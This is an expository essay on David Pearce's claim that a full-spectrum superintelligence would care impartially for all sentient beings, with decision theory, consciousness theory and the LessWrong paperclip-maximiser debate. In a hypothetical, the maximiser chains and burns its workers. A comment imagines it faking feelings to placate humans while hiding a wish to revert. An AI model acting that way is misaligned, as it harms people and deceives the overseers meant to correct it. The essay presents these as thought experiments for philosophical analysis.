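# Full-spectrum superintelligence and the ideal rational agent that weighs all sentient experience impartially

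## What the question is and the terms it needs

Full-spectrum superintelligence is an idealised mind that knows everything science and mathematics describe from the outside, and also knows what it is like to be each creature that has experiences. The name comes from the British philosopher David Pearce, whose main cause is the abolition of suffering through biotechnology. His idea raises the question of whether having all this knowledge would lead a mind to care about all these creatures equally.

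Pearce (2012) argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that a full-spectrum superintelligence would weigh all sentient experience impartially. In his view, a mind that does not know how others feel is not yet superintelligent, because it is ignorant of part of the natural world, just as it would be if it did not know the second law of thermodynamics. He holds that a mind that did know would act on that knowledge. He also claims that the ideal rational agent, the perfect chooser that decision theorists use as a standard, would weigh interests by their strength, regardless of whose they are. Sceptics reply that a mind could know how a creature feels without caring about it, and that an agent can reason faultlessly in pursuit of almost any goal.

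The idea of an impartial judge is much older than this debate. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), judged conduct by whether an impartial spectator would approve of it. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), held that from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than the equal good of another. Pearce adds the claim that enough understanding would by itself turn a mind into such a judge.

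### The ideal rational agent

Decision theory is the study of how to choose, especially when the outcome of each option is uncertain. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013), a primer posted to the internet forum LessWrong, describes the field's normative branch as the study of what an ideal agent would choose, meaning one that is perfectly rational and has infinite computing power. Nobody is such an agent, but the ideal is a standard for judging real people, who fall short of it when, for instance, they let money they have already spent influence what they do next.

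The agent has preferences, which rank the possible outcomes from better to worse. A utility function turns the ranking into numbers: the more the agent prefers an outcome, the higher its number. The expected utility of an act, in the definition of Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each weight is the probability that the act will lead to that outcome. In symbols, with $p_a(o)$ for the probability that act $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $u(o)$ for the utility of that outcome:

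$$EU(a)=\sum_o p_a(o)\,u(o)$$

The ideal agent picks the act with the highest total. Take crazy88's example of a penniless woman for whom nothing has utility 0, a million dollars has utility 1000 and three million has utility 1500. She may have a million for certain, or toss a coin for three million or nothing:

- the sure million: 1 × 1000 = 1000
- the coin toss: 0.5 × 1500 + 0.5 × 0 = 750

She should take the sure million, even though the toss is worth more on average in dollars (1.5 million against 1 million). Her utilities represent her preferences, not amounts of money. They don't measure happiness either, as crazy88 says explicitly, and this matters a good deal for Pearce's thesis. For example, a collector who would rather complete his set of stamps than be happy still has a valid utility function.

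The usual justification for putting such numbers on preferences is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and shows that the agent behaves as if maximising expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions. First, the agent can compare any two lotteries. Second, its preferences are not circular. Third, if it prefers an apple to an orange, it still does when each has the same chance of being replaced by some third thing. Fourth, if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B for certain.

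The standard defence of these conditions is that breaking them leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose a reader prefers novel x to novel y, y to z, and z to x. She starts with z, swaps it for y, swaps y for x, and then pays a cent to swap x for z. She now has z again but is a cent poorer, and the same preferences would lead her to repeat the trades.

Her mistake lies in how her preferences fit together, and it would be the same whatever the three novels were. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson call the theory "a minimal account of rationality" because it leaves aside which desires are appropriate. The Encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four sources of live disputes about expected utility, none of which concerns whom an agent should care for: infinite value, goods that resist comparison,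 imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

### Three senses of "rational"

Much of the disagreement over Pearce's thesis comes from a word with three meanings. An example from crazy88's primer makes them easy to tell apart. Jane is choosing between hamburger and monkfish in a restaurant she does not know. The monkfish will be wonderful if the chef is good and terrible if the chef is bad, while the hamburger will be edible either way.

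Jane could go wrong in her beliefs, by convincing herself against the evidence that the chef is world-class. She could also go wrong in her choice of means. If she wants above all not to go hungry, ordering no main course is worse than ordering the hamburger, whoever the chef is. Perhaps she could also go wrong in her ends. In a comment beneath the primer, Pearce argued that Jane is irrational to order the hamburger even if she makes neither of the other mistakes, because she discounts the "much stronger preference of a cow not to be harmed".

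Another commenter answered that people on the forum use "rationality" to mean believing true things and getting what you want, and that neither determines what you should want. Pearce disagreed, replying that an ideal agent would not arbitrarily let a weaker preference override a stronger one. He thinks people do this because they can easily access only their own preferences, a limit on human knowledge that technology could remove.

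A full-spectrum superintelligence has true beliefs and effective means by definition, so the dispute is about its ends, meaning what it would want. Its omniscience simplifies the question, because when an agent knows everything and faces no risk, its beliefs coincide with the facts and, as *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* puts it, "nothing need be said about belief".

### Experience and impartial concern

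Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, including pleasant and unpleasant ones. It differs from sapience, the capacity to think, though people often use one word for the other. A commenter whom Pearce addresses as Rob also distinguished behaving and functioning like a creature in pain (crying out, pulling away) from actually feeling something. A robot might do the first without feeling anything. Rob thought it obvious that cows have the functional kind of sentience but unclear whether they have the felt kind. Pearce, whose thesis is about the felt kind, took it to be beyond reasonable doubt that cows feel pain.

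First-person facts are facts about what an experience is like for the subject who has it. Someone blind from birth can learn all the optics and neurology of vision and still not know what red looks like. Pearce insists that such facts are as objective a part of nature as the mass of the electron, even though each concerns a particular subject.

Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, on an axis that runs from agony through a neutral point to bliss. Pearce's complaint against Jane rests on a comparison of hedonic tone, since she would enjoy a veggieburger almost as much as a hamburger, while having one's throat cut is dreadful. He also holds that this axis is a measure of what matters that is built into the world. One can use the term without accepting this much larger claim.

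Impartial concern means giving equal weight to equally strong interests, whoever has them. It does not mean giving every being the same weight. Suppose a vet has one dose of painkiller to give either to a dog with a crushed paw or to the dog's owner, who has a mild headache. If every being had an equal claim to the dose, the vet would have to toss a coin. If equal interests count equally, the dog gets it because its interest in relief is far stronger. If their conditions were reversed, the owner would get it. By the same principle, a creature with very faint experiences would have only a weak claim.

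A formula shows how this bears on the ideal agent. Let $v_i(x)$ stand for how well outcome $x$ serves the interests of subject $i$, and let $w_i$ be the weight that the agent gives to that subject:

$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i(x)$$

An egoist gives her own experience a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0. Most people give a lot of weight to themselves and their families, some to strangers and very little to cattle. The impartial agent gives the same weight to every sentient being's experience. All of them can maximise expected utility and meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions, so Pearce has to show that something other than consistency singles out the impartial weights.

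The formula also assumes that adding is the right way to combine interests and that one scale can measure everyone's. The theorem does not provide that scale. It fixes each agent's utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, much like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and it gives no rule for matching one agent's units to another's.

### From moral truth to motive

One way to close the gap is to appeal to moral truth. A commenter called pragmatist did not share Pearce's view that reason requires giving all perspectives equal weight, but outlined how an argument from moral truth might work. If it is true that harming cows is bad, then a mind with no false or missing beliefs will believe it, and someone who correctly believes an act is bad should, other things equal, not do it.

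The argument depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. To get from what the mind should do to what it would do, the argument also needs something like motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. That motivation could still be outweighed by a stronger one. The reply on the forum was that the argument shows only that a rational agent would believe whatever moral facts there are, not that there are any or that they favour the cow.

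People use "moral realism" to mean different things. Rob pointed out that a minimal definition requires only that moral statements can be true or false and that some are true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, accepts that much but rejects the label because he denies that moral truths would motivate every possible mind. Pearce says he does not need realism, since letting a weak preference beat a strong one merely because of whose it is would be irrational whether or not realism is true.

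### Three claims in one thesis

Pearce's thesis contains three claims that his prose tends to run together:

1. The understanding claim: nobody fully knows another's experience without representing how it feels.
2. The motivation claim: whoever represents another's suffering in that way is moved to end it.
3. The impartiality claim: an ideally rational agent weighs every subject's interests by their strength alone.

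The first two are easy to confuse. Pearce considers the obvious counterexample, the sociopath who knows that his victims suffer and does not care. He answers that the sociopath knows that the victim is in pain but not how the pain feels. Pearce contrasts him with people who have mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel pain when they see someone else being hurt, and argues that nobody could wantonly hurt others while feeling their pain as his own. Pearce is making one claim about what knowledge requires and another about how it affects the knower. Rob separated them by asking whether a mind must experience a feeling to know all the facts about it, and whether a mind could experience anguish without wanting it to stop.

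Any one of the three claims could be true while the other two are false. Imagine a torturer who grasps his victim's pain completely, and who could have done so only by representing it as it feels. He enjoys what he finds and carries on. If such a man is possible, and if he is making no error of reasoning, then the understanding claim holds and the other two fail. (Pearce would say that he is not possible.)

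If a machine could know everything about a creature's pain from a model of its brain while feeling nothing, the understanding claim would be false. The motivation claim could still be true, because it requires only that any mind which did represent the pain as it feels would want it to stop. A mother who winces at a stranger's child's pain as well as her own child's, but helps her own child first, is consistent with the motivation claim. If she is not being irrational, the impartiality claim is false.

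Finally, the impartiality claim does not require fellow feeling. A judge might estimate the strength of each party's interests from behaviour and brain scans, share none of their feelings, and still weigh those interests impartially because she thinks any other policy is arbitrary. She could be right that an ideally rational agent must do the same, even if her knowledge from the outside is complete and some minds can vividly represent suffering without being moved by it. If she is right, such minds would be irrational, though they could still exist.

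Pearce's conclusion about superintelligence needs more than one of the claims. Together, the claims about understanding and motivation imply that a mind that knew everything would be moved by all the suffering there is. But such a mind could still be moved most by its own pain, so it would not necessarily have equal concern for everyone. Pearce warns against a similar mistake, which is to infer that everyone seeks happiness for all from the fact that everyone seeks happiness, and he gives Genghis Khan as a counterexample. To get to equal concern, he treats egocentric bias, the extra weight that people give to their own experiences because those experiences are their own, as a factual error, the delusion that the world centres on oneself. Somebody who believed that would be mistaken, but it is harder to say what fact a person has got wrong if she knows that she is not the centre of the world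 and still cares most about herself.

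## What David Pearce means by full-spectrum superintelligence

Pearce argued for abolishing suffering in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). He set out the idea of full-spectrum superintelligence in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, a chapter in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, which is about whether technology will soon produce minds far more capable than ours. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), he discussed consciousness and computers at greater length and summed up full-spectrum superintelligence as "Turing plus Shulgin". Alan Turing founded the theory of computation, and Alexander Shulgin was a chemist who designed psychedelic drugs and recorded what it was like to take them. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have mastered both men's subjects.

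Superintelligence is usually defined by performance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word common, defines it as any intellect that far outperforms humans in practically every field. A machine could meet that definition without feeling anything, and it could have almost any goal. In *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, a set of slides from 2024, Pearce defines artificial superintelligence similarly but treats such a system as only one ingredient of the mind he is describing. He calls it a zombie, the philosophical term for something that may behave intelligently but has no experiences. Full-spectrum superintelligence combines this system with brain implants and biological minds that have rewritten genes and much richer experience.

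This is partly a change of subject, but Pearce also thinks that a zombie would fail a broad enough performance test. Some people spend their lives investigating consciousness, by taking unusual drugs or working out which brain states go with which feelings. A machine that beats humans at everything has to beat them at this too, and Pearce doubts that a system with no experience could even understand what these people were investigating.

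### The six criteria

Pearce lists six things that full-spectrum superintelligence requires, and calls the list provisional and incomplete.

Pearce begins with the binding problem, the question of how the brain combines separate responses into one experience. Different groups of brain cells respond to a ball's colour, edges and motion, yet a person sees one red ball rolling across one room. In Pearce's view, what people call perception is a simulation of their surroundings that the brain runs almost in real time, guided by the senses. He points to patients in whom the simulation partly breaks down. People with simultanagnosia can take in only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia cannot see motion. He says intelligent action would be impossible without any such simulation.

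For Pearce, intelligence also requires a self, or some non-arbitrary equivalent, that is unified at least from moment to moment. He contrasts this with dissociative identity disorder, florid schizophrenia and "your personal computer". He thinks the computer has no such self, however good its output, because it is a collection of algorithms with an operating system.

Perspective-taking is the ability to model other minds, including what they think about one another ("he believes that she hopes that they fear that he wants..."). Pearce credits this ability, together with language, for the success of the human species, and complains that IQ tests ignore it. In support, he cites the "Machiavellian ape" hypothesis, which is a little awkward for him because, as its name suggests, reading minds is as useful for outwitting others as for helping them. Pearce concedes that Machiavellian intelligence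 is an "egocentric parody" of the empathetic intelligence he has in mind.

A full-spectrum superintelligence must also have a metric of importance, a way to tell what matters from what is trivial. Pearce compares calendrical prodigies, who can name the weekday of any date, with Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. Hardly anyone else could do either, but only Perelman's feat seems to matter much. Pearce wants a theory of intelligence to state its metric of importance openly, and admits that what matters is "hugely contentious". He does not say what the metric is at this point in the essay.

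Full-spectrum superintelligence also includes the ability to reason and solve problems in many kinds of consciousness, such as dreams, echolocation, humour, psychedelic states and others that no creature has yet put to use. Pearce illustrates this with a fable about a tribe of people blind from birth. One member takes a drug that gives him visual experiences and becomes convinced that they are profoundly significant. He is right, as any sighted person knows, but he cannot explain why, and he sounds psychotic to the rest of the tribe. They are excellent reasoners, but better logic would not help them understand him because they lack visual experience and the concepts that come with it. Pearce thinks humans are in the same position with most possible experiences.

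The last item on Pearce's list is skill at mathematics, pattern-matching and following rules, which IQ tests do measure. He calls it "autistic" intelligence, which is a bad name because autistic people plainly have feelings and know that they do. He considers it indispensable to science but not enough for full-spectrum superintelligence. It is the only item that he is sure faster computers will improve.

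Pearce uses binding and the unified self to exclude digital computers from full-spectrum superintelligence. He relies mainly on perspective-taking and the metric of importance to argue that a full-spectrum superintelligence would be benevolent.

### From knowing to caring

Pearce opens that argument by granting the sceptic a good deal. Intelligence and benevolence look like separate things, he says, and there is nothing obviously incoherent about a malevolent God. His reasons for thinking that they nonetheless go together are scattered over several parts of the essay. Put in order, they run:

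1. Representation comes in degrees. A mind can represent the formal properties of another mind well and its feelings badly or not at all.
2. First-person facts are part of nature, so a mind that cannot represent them is ignorant of nature. A full-spectrum superintelligence has no such ignorance.
3. A full representation of pain includes its awfulness. Anyone who thinks that another's agony doesn't matter has not fully represented it.
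4. A mind that represents this awfulness is moved to end it.
5. So a full-spectrum superintelligence, which represents everyone's pain fully, cares about all of it.

The fourth step is the claim about motivation. Pearce writes that the mind cares "in virtue of its full-spectrum representational capacities", but does not state the claim separately.

The premise that representation comes in degrees is hard to dispute, but the premise about ignorance is less secure. It rests on Pearce's assumption, made "provisionally at least", that mental states are identical with physical states. If they are, an experience happens at a particular place and time like anything else in nature, and science has to explain it. It doesn't follow that the only way to know an experience is to have one like it. The fable of the blind tribe is the best support he offers for that further step.

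The argument depends mostly on the premise about awfulness. Pearce doubts that the sentence "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" makes sense. He seems to be right, at least if the speaker means that her agony doesn't matter to her. But "He is in agony, but that doesn't matter to me" is intelligible, though callous. Pearce answers, as he does about the sociopath, that the speaker has not adequately represented the other man's pain. That may be true of every callous human who has ever lived, but it is a guess about all possible minds, unless caring is part of what he means by "adequate".

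A superintelligence that completely understood a scene of torture would represent the torturer's enjoyment and his wish to continue, as well as the victim's pain and her wish for it to stop. If representing a wish fully means sharing it, the superintelligence would have conflicting wishes, and something else would have to decide in the victim's favour. Pearce could reply that her pain is much stronger than the torturer's pleasure. That may be true, but the superintelligence would still have to compare the two feelings, and having them both is not enough to do that.

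Pearce uses the example of a hand in a fire to explain how the awfulness of pain leads to action. People pull the hand out without first trying to derive an "ought" from an "is", a notorious problem in moral philosophy, because an "ought" is already part of the pain: I ought not to be in this dreadful state. By extension, he suggests, a superintelligence might carry out a "metaphorical hand-withdrawal" for every suffering creature it could ever reach.

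Pearce's example doesn't quite fit the physiology, since the spinal cord starts to jerk the hand away before the person feels the pain. A better example might be a cook who picks up a dish that is too hot and hurries to put it down. She feels the demand that Pearce describes, but it can be outweighed, since she may hold on to the dish if a child is standing underneath.

The more serious difficulty with the analogy is that the hand, the pain and the arm that moves all belong to one creature. Pearce extends it to many creatures by imagining a mind that feels other people's pain as its own, the way people with mirror-touch synaesthesia are supposed to. If caring requires this, the mind cares because it suffers along with everyone else. We can't infer from the analogy whether a mind that knows of their suffering in some other way would care.

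Pearce's confidence varies over the course of the essay. When he first makes the argument, he states that "Full-spectrum intelligence is friendly intelligence." Later he says that such a mind weighs all first-person facts "as an idealisation, at least", and that "perhaps" it will act for all who suffer, though what this would mean in practice is unclear. Near the end he says that the only honest answer to what superintelligence would be like is probably that we don't know. "Friendly" also doesn't mean friendly to humans in particular. He doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want meat-eating apes such as humans to go on living in their present form, though he thinks it might turn them into something happier and could not wantonly hurt them.

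### A descendant of biological humans

In the overview chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues, including Pearce, distinguish two scenarios. In one, software becomes intelligent enough to improve itself and leaves humans behind. In the other, humans enhance themselves until they are no longer recognisably human. Pearce expects full-spectrum superintelligence to come from enhanced humans, who would edit their own genes with the help of ordinary, unfeeling AI. Each round of editing would make them better at designing the next. He applies to people what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

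One of Pearce's examples shows how hard this would be. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor called NR2B, which made them better at learning but also more sensitive to pain. A person who tried the same edit might compensate with a variant of another gene, SCN9A, that raises the pain threshold, but would then have to find out what else that variant did. Pearce expects software to help with such calculations, and concedes that there will probably be accidents and personal tragedies.

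Pearce starts from living organisms because the character of experience may depend on fine details of their cells. The nerve cells behind sight and hearing differ in ways that look trivial under the microscope, yet seeing and hearing are nothing alike. If small molecular changes can produce new kinds of experience, a species that already has experiences and can alter its own cells is well placed to explore them. To make this safer, he would first raise people's normal level of happiness so that a bad drug experience became physiologically impossible.

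*Singularity Hypotheses* includes short responses to most of its chapters, and the only one to Pearce's is by the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh. He recalls that in the 1980s roboticists tried to build robots from the bottom up, testing each simple behaviour before adding the next. The second level caused errors in the first, and by the fourth the side effects overwhelmed the project. Nourbakhsh expects the same to happen when people edit their own genomes, unless they have a simulator as faithful as the real world. He criticises Pearce for putting faith in a sudden technical leap, as the prophets of runaway AI do. This is a fair criticism of Pearce's route to superintelligence and his timetable, but Nourbakhsh does not discuss the chapter's most ambitious claim, that a mind that understood all suffering would care about it.

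### Why Pearce rules out digital computers

Pearce thinks full-spectrum superintelligence can be reached only by a biological route, not a digital one, because a digital computer cannot be a subject of experience in his view.

Pearce's argument starts from an analogy with the population of China. If 1.3 billion people joined hands, nobody would expect a single mind to appear. A brain consists of roughly 80 billion nerve cells, each enclosed in a membrane, which send each other signals. If the cells are separate in the way that people are, Pearce sees no more reason to expect a single mind from them, even if every cell has a speck of experience. Since brains do have unified minds, he concludes that the cells cannot be separate in that way. He doesn't think it helps that the cells for redness and the cells for motion fire at the same moment, because many people can also clap at the same moment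 without becoming one person.

Pearce looks for an alternative in quantum physics. While a quantum system remains coherent, its parts can share a joint state that is more than a list of their individual states. Pearce conjectures that when someone sees a red ball roll past, the brain cells that respond to its colour, shape and motion are briefly in one such state, and that the experience is what this state is like from the inside. The conjecture also requires a form of panpsychism, the view that the world is made of experience in some very simple form. Engineers treat quantum effects in a digital computer as noise to design around. Pearce therefore concludes that the computer remains a collection of separate parts and has no unified mind, whatever program it runs.

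The best-known objection comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who estimated how quickly a brain would lose this kind of coherence. This loss, called decoherence, happens much faster in warm, noisy surroundings. Pearce gives Tegmark's figure as $10^{-13}$ seconds in the 2012 essay and as around $10^{-15}$ seconds in the 2020 chapter. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, so even on the longer figure, some 50 billion coherent states could follow one another between one firing and the next. Critics conclude that such states are far too brief to be of any use to the brain.

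Pearce accepts the estimate for the sake of argument and asks what it would feel like to be this rapid succession of states. A film shown at 30 frames a second looks continuous, so perhaps experience is like a film with ten trillion frames a second or more. Signals from the eyes are much slower, but they would only have to select which frames occurred.

The comparison with film answers less than it seems to, because a film looks continuous to a separate viewer whose slower eyes blend the frames together, whereas in Pearce's theory the frames are the viewer. Pearce himself says the dispute is over whether evolution could have put brief coherent states in the brain to use, not whether they occur. He thinks it did, and predicts that a sufficiently sensitive instrument would find states that match the objects a person is seeing, where most scientists would expect noise. He says no existing instrument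 is sensitive enough. He also describes his proposal as "little more than philosophical hand-waving", and acknowledges that most AI researchers who have a view on such theories think them idiosyncratic at best.

Functionalists reject the whole approach. They hold that a state is a pain because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Damage causes the state, and the state makes the creature wince, pull away and want relief. On this view, if silicon chips took over the work of someone's neurons without changing how they functioned together, she would go on feeling what she felt before, and insisting on living cells is "carbon chauvinism".

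Pearce replies that functionalists are inconsistent when they say both that experience is identical with information processing and that the processing generates experience, since nothing generates itself. This is an objection to loose wording, and a careful functionalist can drop the word "generates". His comparison with chess is better. Someone with the written record of a game can replay every move without knowing what the pieces felt like to the touch. In the same way, a program might reproduce everything a brain does and leave out the experience. A functionalist will object that the texture of the pieces makes no difference to the game, while pain makes a great difference to what people do.

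Pearce agrees about pain. He argues that experience must have effects, since otherwise it could not cause anyone to talk about it. This is why he suspects that digital computers will never do everything that conscious minds can, which makes his position easier to test than it first appears. He also allows that a non-biological quantum computer might have a unified mind in the distant future.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are relevant to that suspicion. Pearce classes them as zombie intelligence. He expects AI to overtake humans soon in speed, memory and capacity to learn, but calls digital zombies "idiots savants" because they have no access to experience. He says building them out of carbon would not help, because they would still be classical computers. Yet language models write fluently about pain and the binding problem. Pearce can answer that they learned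 to do so from text by people who have experiences. That is reasonable, but it weakens the link between having experiences and being able to discuss them. As these systems learn to do more, he can reserve fewer abilities for conscious minds.

Pearce's case for benevolence does not depend on this physics. If he is wrong about binding and a digital computer can feel, a full-spectrum superintelligence could be digital, and his argument that knowing leads to caring would still apply to it. If he is right, the argument gives no reason to expect digital machines to be benevolent, however capable they become. He says a zombie can neither know nor care, so it might treat sentient beings well or terribly depending on its program.

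### Does the definition contain the conclusion?

Suppose someone defines a full-spectrum chess player as one who has mastered the openings, the endgame and the truth that chess is the finest thing in life. All full-spectrum chess players would then love chess by definition, but that wouldn't show whether skill at chess leads to love of it.

Pearce's metric of importance looks like the same trick. He defines a full-spectrum superintelligence as able to tell what matters, and he takes the pleasure-pain axis to be the measure of what matters, so by definition the mind recognises that suffering matters. In one passage he goes further and suggests that spreading extremely valuable experiences across the cosmos is a possible criterion of full-spectrum superintelligence. That really is circular, since a mind that understood everything would fail to qualify simply because it declined to spread bliss.

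Pearce's list of six is not circular as it stands. His example of Perelman has nothing to do with pleasure or pain, and a mind could meet the requirement with a metric of mathematical depth. The list would become circular only if he required the metric to be hedonic.

Pearce's best reply is that people discover that agony matters by being in it, much as they discover that sugar is sweet by tasting it, so he isn't decreeing anything. A mind that knew every experience first-hand would therefore discover the metric of importance for itself, and Pearce could drop it from his list without losing anything. He considers the objection that pain seems important to us only because caring about it helped our ancestors survive. He answers that people can doubt the importance of agony only while they are not in it.

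This saves the definition, but makes it depend again on the meaning of "adequate". A person in agony learns that her pain is terrible and has to stop. For an observer to learn that he has to stop it, his representation of the pain must be as urgent for him as the pain is for her, and Pearce counts any representation without that urgency as incomplete. He may have independent grounds for this. For instance, people who come closer to feeling another's pain might turn out to learn things about it that more detached observers miss. His argument would then make a claim about minds that could be false. But if the only sign that a representation is complete is that the mind cares, he has simply made caring part of the definition of a complete representation.

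## The paperclip maximiser that understands pain

Pearce's argument would fail if a mind could represent agony completely and do nothing about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a candidate in 2013, in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88's decision theory primer. It was a paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. LessWrong users call it Clippy.

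The exchange began with Pearce's complaint about Jane and her hamburger. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful agent could know perfectly well that it was making people miserable and not care, because their misery had nothing to do with paperclips. Pearce replied at length, other users joined in, and the thread became bad-tempered in places. Pearce later collected his replies and his other comments on the forum in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014).

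Yudkowsky was arguing against a view of happiness that he had come to share after reading Pearce at sixteen. He says he gave it up in 2003, when he thought he had worked out why happiness seems so compelling.

Pearce and Yudkowsky disagreed about less than it appears. Pearce accepted that an unfeeling machine might turn cows and humans alike into paperclips, and had assumed that Yudkowsky feared this. But he could not accept that a machine would do this while understanding what its victims felt.

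### How the maximiser works

The maximiser has a model of the world, which gives the probability of each outcome if it takes a given action. It has a way of counting the paperclips in each outcome. And it has a rule, which is to take the action with the highest expected count:

$$EC(a)=\sum_o p_a(o)\,N(o)$$

This is the formula for expected utility with $N(o)$, the number of paperclips in outcome $o$, in place of the utility. Yudkowsky specified that the agent just counts paperclips and isn't after some more abstract thing called utility, which might have to meet further standards such as not being arbitrary. So telling the agent that its preference is arbitrary would have no effect unless that changed its estimate of how many paperclips there would be.

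Suppose it runs a wire mill with human workers and can run the machines hot or cool. Hot machines make 1,000 paperclips an hour but burn the workers' hands, while cool ones make 700. If the maximiser knew nothing about pain, it would run them hot. Then it learns what burns do to people, and predicts a 60% chance that the workers will wreck a hot machine before it makes anything:

- hot: 0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 0 = 400
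- cool: 1 × 700 = 700

It switches to cool, which a visitor might mistake for concern for the workers. A week later it finds a way to chain them up so that they can't reach the controls. The hot setting is worth 1,000 again, so it goes back to burning them. What it learned about pain affected only the probabilities and not $N$, because an outcome with 1,000 paperclips and ten burned workers still has 1,000 paperclips in it.

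The maximiser uses the same rule to decide whether to alter itself. One commenter pointed out that if humans were strong and wise enough to obstruct it, it might give itself real joys and sorrows so that they would let it make more paperclips. If they weren't wise enough to notice, it might also leave itself a hidden desire to change back at a convenient moment.

Another comment, apparently also by Yudkowsky, based the challenge to Pearce on three questions of fact: how many paperclips an action would lead to, which plans would lead to unusually many, and which possible minds would be good at answering the first two questions. If a superintelligence can answer all three, someone can connect its answers to a motor and get a paperclip maximiser. So anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, has to say which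 of these questions a superintelligence couldn't answer.

### The curable paperclip fetishist

Pearce replied that such a machine is ignorant. Discovering consciousness would teach it something he considers momentous about nature, and he could not see how its goals would survive. Intelligent minds revise their assumptions when the evidence surprises them. Anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture, he wrote, "simply hasn't understood it".

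He compared the maximiser to an inventor who supposedly "could" grasp the second law of thermodynamics while building a perpetual motion machine. If the inventor really grasped it, he would stop. But he would stop because he wants a machine that works and would now predict that he won't get one. Learning about agony wouldn't lead Clippy to predict that it won't get any paperclips.

Pearce's better argument concerns a human who loves paperclips. He thinks we know roughly how to create such a person. We could imprint him on paperclips early, as Konrad Lorenz got goslings to follow him, put electrodes in his reward and punishment centres, and promise him virgins in the afterlife for making paperclips. Paperclips would then seem supremely valuable to him, and their value would seem to be a property of the paperclips themselves.

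If the connections between his brain's emotional centres and the areas that represent paperclips were cut, or if drugs blocked his dopamine and opioids, paperclips would stop seeming to matter to him. Pearce says that if he is intelligent, he will learn enough neuroscience to realise that all their value came from his own pleasure and pain. Agony is different because it isn't about an object. A man in agony doesn't need to believe anything about the world outside him for it to be awful. Pearce concludes that all value comes from the pleasure-pain axis, and that a sufficiently clever paperclip lover would discover this and be cured.

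A user called Sarokrae replied that Pearce had described a different creature from Yudkowsky's maximiser. Pearce's fetishist wants pleasure and gets it from paperclips, so his love of paperclips fades when someone moves the electrodes. The maximiser wants paperclips, and values any pleasures it has only so far as they lead to more paperclips. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that the machine's goal doesn't derive from a reward centre that someone could disconnect.

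The argument has a problem even when applied to humans. A father's concern for his daughter when she breaks her arm also depends on his emotional centres, and the right surgery or drugs would presumably stop him minding. If that shows that the value of paperclips is only subjective, it seems to show the same about concern for other people's pain. Only the value of the father's own pain and pleasure clearly passes Pearce's test, which doesn't help Pearce show that a mind would care about everyone's. Knowing where a love comes from also doesn't usually end it, since parents who read about oxytocin go on loving their children.

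### Knowing about happiness without having any

Yudkowsky's main reply was that one can understand a mind without being built like it, just as he can understand a machine motivated by paperclips without being motivated by them himself. Clippy could work out how Pearce's brain represents happiness, how much he would give up for it, and why he writes papers about how hard it is to put into words. Nothing Pearce did would surprise it. Yudkowsky takes knowledge to be the ability to rule out ways the world might have been, and by that standard Clippy would have nothing left to learn about happiness.

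Yudkowsky also tried to explain why this sounds wrong. A brain has to steer its owner towards some things and away from others, but she can't see how it does this. She notices only that happiness is desirable, and treats desirability as a property of happiness. In his view, she is perceiving her brain's instruction to pursue it. When she imagines another mind that understands happiness, she uses her own happiness as the model, so she imagines that mind with the same instruction. She therefore can't picture a mind that understands happiness without wanting it, and mistakes this limit of her imagination for a fact about minds in general.

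Yudkowsky thinks a feeling of agony is like an order to attack that a spy has intercepted. The spy knows what the order means, what the soldiers will do when they get it, and why, but she feels no urge to attack because she isn't one of them. Similarly, anyone can read the agony in another brain without being moved by it the way that brain is.

Pearce would object that an order doesn't feel like anything, so the comparison leaves out what the argument is about. When he says he wants to understand bats, he means he wants to know what echolocation is like, not just to predict where the bat will fly. Another user, ArisKatsaris, concluded that the disagreement was only about the word "understanding".

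That is partly right, but two substantive questions remain: whether a perfect predictor would be missing any facts, and whether a machine looking for paperclips would ever come across them. Yudkowsky stressed that Pearce can't define understanding as something richer than prediction and then assume that a good predictor must acquire it. A user called wedrifid compared Clippy to a microchip engineer who could learn about analytic cubism if anyone paid her to. Pearce replied, as he does in his essay, that an agent that ignorant isn't superintelligent. If he is right, Clippy doesn't count as superintelligent but is still just as good at making paperclips.

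### Would Pearce have to make paperclips?

Someone on the thread turned Pearce's remark about torture around by saying that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood their appeal. Yudkowsky argued more carefully that if knowing what a state is like requires having it and acting on it, then Pearce doesn't know what it is like to be a sentient paperclip maximiser, since he isn't making paperclips. So either Pearce understands other minds as poorly as a paperclip maximiser does, or it is possible to understand a mind's motives without sharing them.

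Pearce tried to imagine a mind with two scales of value, one running from agony to bliss and the other for having or lacking paperclips. He asked how such a mind would choose between them, and admitted that he was "floundering". His best guess was that the paperclip scale couldn't exist, because nothing can matter to anyone without hedonic tone.

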